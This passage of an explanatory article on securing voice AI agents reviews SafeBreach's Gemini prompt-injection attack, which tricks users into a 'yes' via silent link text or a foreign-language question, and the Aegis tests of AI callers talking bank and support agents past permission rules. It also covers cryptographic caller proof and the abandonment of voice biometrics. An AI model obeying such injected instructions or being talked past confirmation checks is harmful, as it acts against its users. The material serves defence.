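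The application has to enforce these rules in ordinary code after the model proposes a tool call. If the rules exist only in the model's instructions, an attacker who can mislead the model may be able to make it break them.

Some mistakes will still get through, so after a tool call the agent should check what actually changed, repair any mismatch and tell the user the outcome. Xu and colleagues call these steps "agency closure". A short report of every completed action would give Priya a chance to notice an email she never requested.

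### When "yes" approves something unheard

The simplest confirmation is a spoken one. It probably protected the San Diego viewers from buying dollhouses, and Voxtral-Mini's tendency to ask before sending an email interrupted some of the hidden-instruction attacks. The attackers who made an Echo talk to itself bypassed spoken confirmation by recording their own "yes". In the Gemini case, which SafeBreach disclosed in June 2026, the real user said "yes".

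The attack started with a message to the victim's phone. When the victim asked Gemini to read out their notifications, the instruction in the message entered the conversation. An older version of the attack told Gemini to act later, when the user said something ordinary such as "thanks". Google had blocked that version, and Gemini refused every time SafeBreach's researcher tried it. But if Gemini first asked whether to open the window and the user replied "yes", the window opened. The researcher inferred that Google's safeguard compared the user's last words with Gemini's last reply to check whether the "yes" made sense as permission.

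The attacker therefore needed Gemini to ask a question that the safeguard would detect but the user would miss. SafeBreach found two ways to do this. Gemini did not read the text of clickable links aloud, so it could show the question about the window as link text on the screen while asking aloud whether the user was still there. It could also ask about the window in a language the user did not know, then add a harmless question in English. In both cases, the user answered the question they had understood, and the safeguard treated the reply as an answer to the question about the window.

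A voice interface makes this easier. Gemini turns on the microphone automatically after asking a question, and people who have their messages read aloud are often driving or have their hands full. In SafeBreach's demonstrations, a "yes" opened a connected window, stored a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and set up a daily task that read out the user's recent messages. SafeBreach does not report how often the attacks succeeded.

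No check on the speaker would have helped, because the user was live, genuine and talking to the agent. Google's fix, the improved content classifier, screens the incoming message. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the change on its own servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks. SafeBreach does not mention any change to how Gemini matches a "yes" to a question. If that matching is unchanged, a message that gets past the classifier could exploit it again.

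Google (2025) had listed a "user confirmation framework", content classifiers and the removal of suspicious links among Gemini's defences two months before SafeBreach reported the problem. Having several layers helped because Google could strengthen one when another failed.

A spoken confirmation would be safer if the application, not the model, worded it from the pending tool call. The application would read out the whole question, such as "Open the bedroom window?", in the user's language and accept a "yes" only for that action. This would close both gaps that SafeBreach found, but a recording, a cloned voice or a person nearby could still answer "yes".

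### Confirmation on a screen

A screen adds protection only if the user has to touch it. In the silent-link attack, the question about the window was on the screen, but the user wasn't looking, and Gemini accepted a spoken answer.

The US standards agency NIST draws a similar distinction for online logins. Under its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a login process shows that the person intends to log in if they have to respond explicitly to each request. Recognising a face is not always enough, because a phone's front camera may capture it while the owner is doing something else. In that case, the guidelines require a deliberate act such as pressing a button. The same reasoning applies to a microphone that is always listening.

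The application should also fill in the on-screen prompt itself, with the real recipient, file or amount, because an injected instruction may change the wording if the model writes it. A smart speaker without a screen can send the prompt to the owner's phone, as Apple's HomePod does for some requests. A driver should not have to read a prompt, so the agent could hold the request until the car has stopped. Users who can't see the screen need an equivalent, such as hearing the full details through an earphone and then pressing a button.

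For a money transfer, the separate credential should not be something the user says aloud. NIST does not count passwords as resistant to replay, because the same password works every time. A spoken PIN has the same weakness, and everyone in the room can hear it. Amazon's four-digit code for Alexa purchases is better than no code, but an attacker could record the owner saying it and play it back. A cryptographic key on a phone avoids this by producing a different response each time.

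Short codes also need a strict limit on guesses. NIST allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row and chose that number with six-digit codes in mind. An attacker who tries 100 different guesses has a 1 per cent chance of finding a random four-digit code, which is too high for an agent that can send money.

### Callers who talk their way past the rules

A business that uses a voice agent has to decide how much to leave to the model's judgement. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested this with mock agents for a bank's call centre, an IT support desk and a logistics company. They used seven models, all of which now have successors: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

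The attacker was another AI system, built on GPT-4o and given a synthetic voice. It adopted one of five personas, such as an impatient customer or a confused older person, and changed its tactics as the call went on. It made 50 attempts at each kind of attack on each model, with up to ten turns per call. The identity checks relied on what the caller knew. The bank agent, for example, asked for a phone number and the answer to a security question. Only one kind of attack tried to get past this check. In the others, which tested permissions, the attacker had valid login details and tried to do more than the caller was allowed to do.

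Li and colleagues compared letting the agent read the customer records directly with letting it only send queries to separate software and receive the results. The table shows the average of their published success rates across the seven models.

| Aim of the attack | Agent reads records (%) | Agent sends queries (%) | Range across models, queries only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
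| Extract private data | 19.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain extra powers | 14.5 | 8.5 | 3.2–14.8 |
| Plant false information | 10.1 | 10.9 | 7.2–15.2 |
| Waste the agent's time | 56.3 | 57.4 | 44.8–71.2 |

The two zero success rates are plausible, because a caller can't persuade an agent to reveal a record it never receives. They are also fairly strong evidence. No successes in 50 attempts on a single model would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, but the upper limit for all seven models together is below 1 per cent.

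Tighter access to data did not stop callers from planting false information, because limiting what an agent may read does not limit what a caller can persuade it to write. The success rate of these attacks rose for five of the seven models, though by less than four percentage points each time, which could be chance.

The high success rates for time-wasting attacks are less alarming than they look. Li and colleagues call time-wasting the most challenging attack, but they counted it as a success if the agent told a joke or answered a general-knowledge question. Such replies use a little of the company's computing time and put no customer's account at risk.

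The set-up may also have made the agents too compliant. The bank agent's instructions forbade it to refuse help or send customers elsewhere, and the mock function for raising a credit limit could approve requests automatically in a test mode. The rates for gaining extra powers partly reflect these choices. If the bank's own software enforces the credit limit, it can still refuse an increase that a caller has talked the agent into requesting.

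In a smaller test with direct access to records, three human callers got past the identity check in 17.7 per cent of attempts on average, more often than the automated attacker did. Switching the attacker's voice from male to female changed success rates by at most two percentage points. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, though Li and colleagues see a possible bias in them.

### Proving which phone is calling

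A bank that no longer trusts voices needs another way to recognise callers. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a cryptographic proof through the call's audio, so the check does not depend on what the caller sounds like.

The two sides share a secret key, K, before any call. During the call, software on each side makes small changes to the live speech, hiding one bit in every 40 milliseconds, or 25 bits a second. Priya's phone first signals that it wants to prove its identity. The bank replies with a challenge made of a random number N and a session number S. The phone then sends back

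response = first 128 bits of HMAC(K, N followed by S)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message, and nobody can feasibly work out the result without the key. The bank does the same calculation and compares the results. Because N is new each time, replaying a recording of an earlier call will not work.

Rabhi and colleagues report that no caller without the key got through. This result does not depend on a threshold, whereas speaker verification does. An attacker guessing at random would have a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of getting through.

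The system's main weakness is that it is slow. A successful first attempt takes 55 seconds, and the average with retries is 63 seconds. Most of that time is spent sending the challenge and the response, which take about 20 seconds each. The rest goes on shorter signals and waiting. The challenge and response are each 128 bits long, but at the default setting about 8 per cent of the hidden bits arrive wrong even on clean audio. The system therefore expands each message to 511 bits, which lets it correct up to 55 errors when about 41 are likely.

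On clean audio, 86 per cent of first attempts succeeded, rising to 99.2 per cent with up to two retries. If errors were independent, only about 1 per cent of long messages would contain more than 55 errors, so the first-attempt failures probably have other causes too. Errors may arrive in clusters, which Rabhi and colleagues say their design does not specifically address. The tests used recorded telephone conversations with simulated noise, echo, filtering and delay, so live calls on real networks may be harder.

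CallShield proves that a phone with the right key is on the line. It does not show who is holding the phone or what that person is allowed to do. A visitor who picks up Priya's unlocked phone would pass the check, and so would speech from a television in the background of her call. The response also covers only N and S, so it does not show that Priya approved any particular transfer. If her phone has an internet connection, the bank's app can show her the payee and the amount and get her approval in a few seconds. CallShield is more useful when the phone has no connection.

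### Voice as a credential today

Official US guidance now rejects voice as proof of identity. NIST's guidelines for government online services state: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST accepts other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only together with a physical device that the person holds. Its general reasons are that biometric traits are not secrets and that the usual error rate does not account for deliberate impersonation.

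The guidelines require a biometric system to accept no more than one stranger in 10,000, and they recommend that fewer than 7 per cent of impersonation attacks succeed in testing. Hong and colleagues tested a voice verifier set to the same limit for strangers, and it accepted at least 43 per cent of the speech from each generator.

Private companies do not have to follow NIST, but several large suppliers have left the voice biometrics market. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* set 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for speaker recognition in its Azure cloud service. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Amazon's equivalent for call centres. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Google removed Speaker ID from its website in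 July 2025.

Microsoft also owns Nuance Gatekeeper, which once dominated the market. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* says support for Gatekeeper ended in two stages, in December 2025 and June 2026. Resemble AI sells a competing product, so its page is weak evidence on its own.

Cloned voices were only part of the reason for these departures. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, said Amazon's and Google's products were cheap but lacked features that large banks needed, including detection of synthetic speech. As that speech became harder to detect, the risk to the companies' reputations made it easier for them to leave. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon pointed customers to another company that sells voice recognition, so it did not reject the method itself.

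OpenAI has taken a firmer position. Mitchell reports that in spring 2024, before the planned release of its voice-cloning tool, OpenAI advised businesses to phase out voice-based authentication. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints. But OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations in voice agents to developers, so its advice does not determine what a particular agent will accept.

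Google's and Amazon's consumer assistants still let a recognised voice unlock some features. This is reasonable for a calendar or a small grocery order, as long as the owner understands that the assistant may also accept a recording of that voice.

Some banks also still accept a customer's voice as verification, though there seems to be no public count of them. In February, *Scam of the day* (2026), from the fraud-advice blog Scamicide, said that many banks still offered voice verification and described it as safe. In October, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) reported on Italian banks' measures against cloned voices.

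Mitchell thinks voice recognition is still useful as one check among several, and that the biggest risk in voice fraud is scams that use synthetic speech against vulnerable people. A caller with a synthetic voice can pose as a bank employee and persuade a customer to reveal a password or approve a payment. On-screen confirmation gives only limited protection against this, because the customer sees the correct payee and amount and approves the payment anyway.
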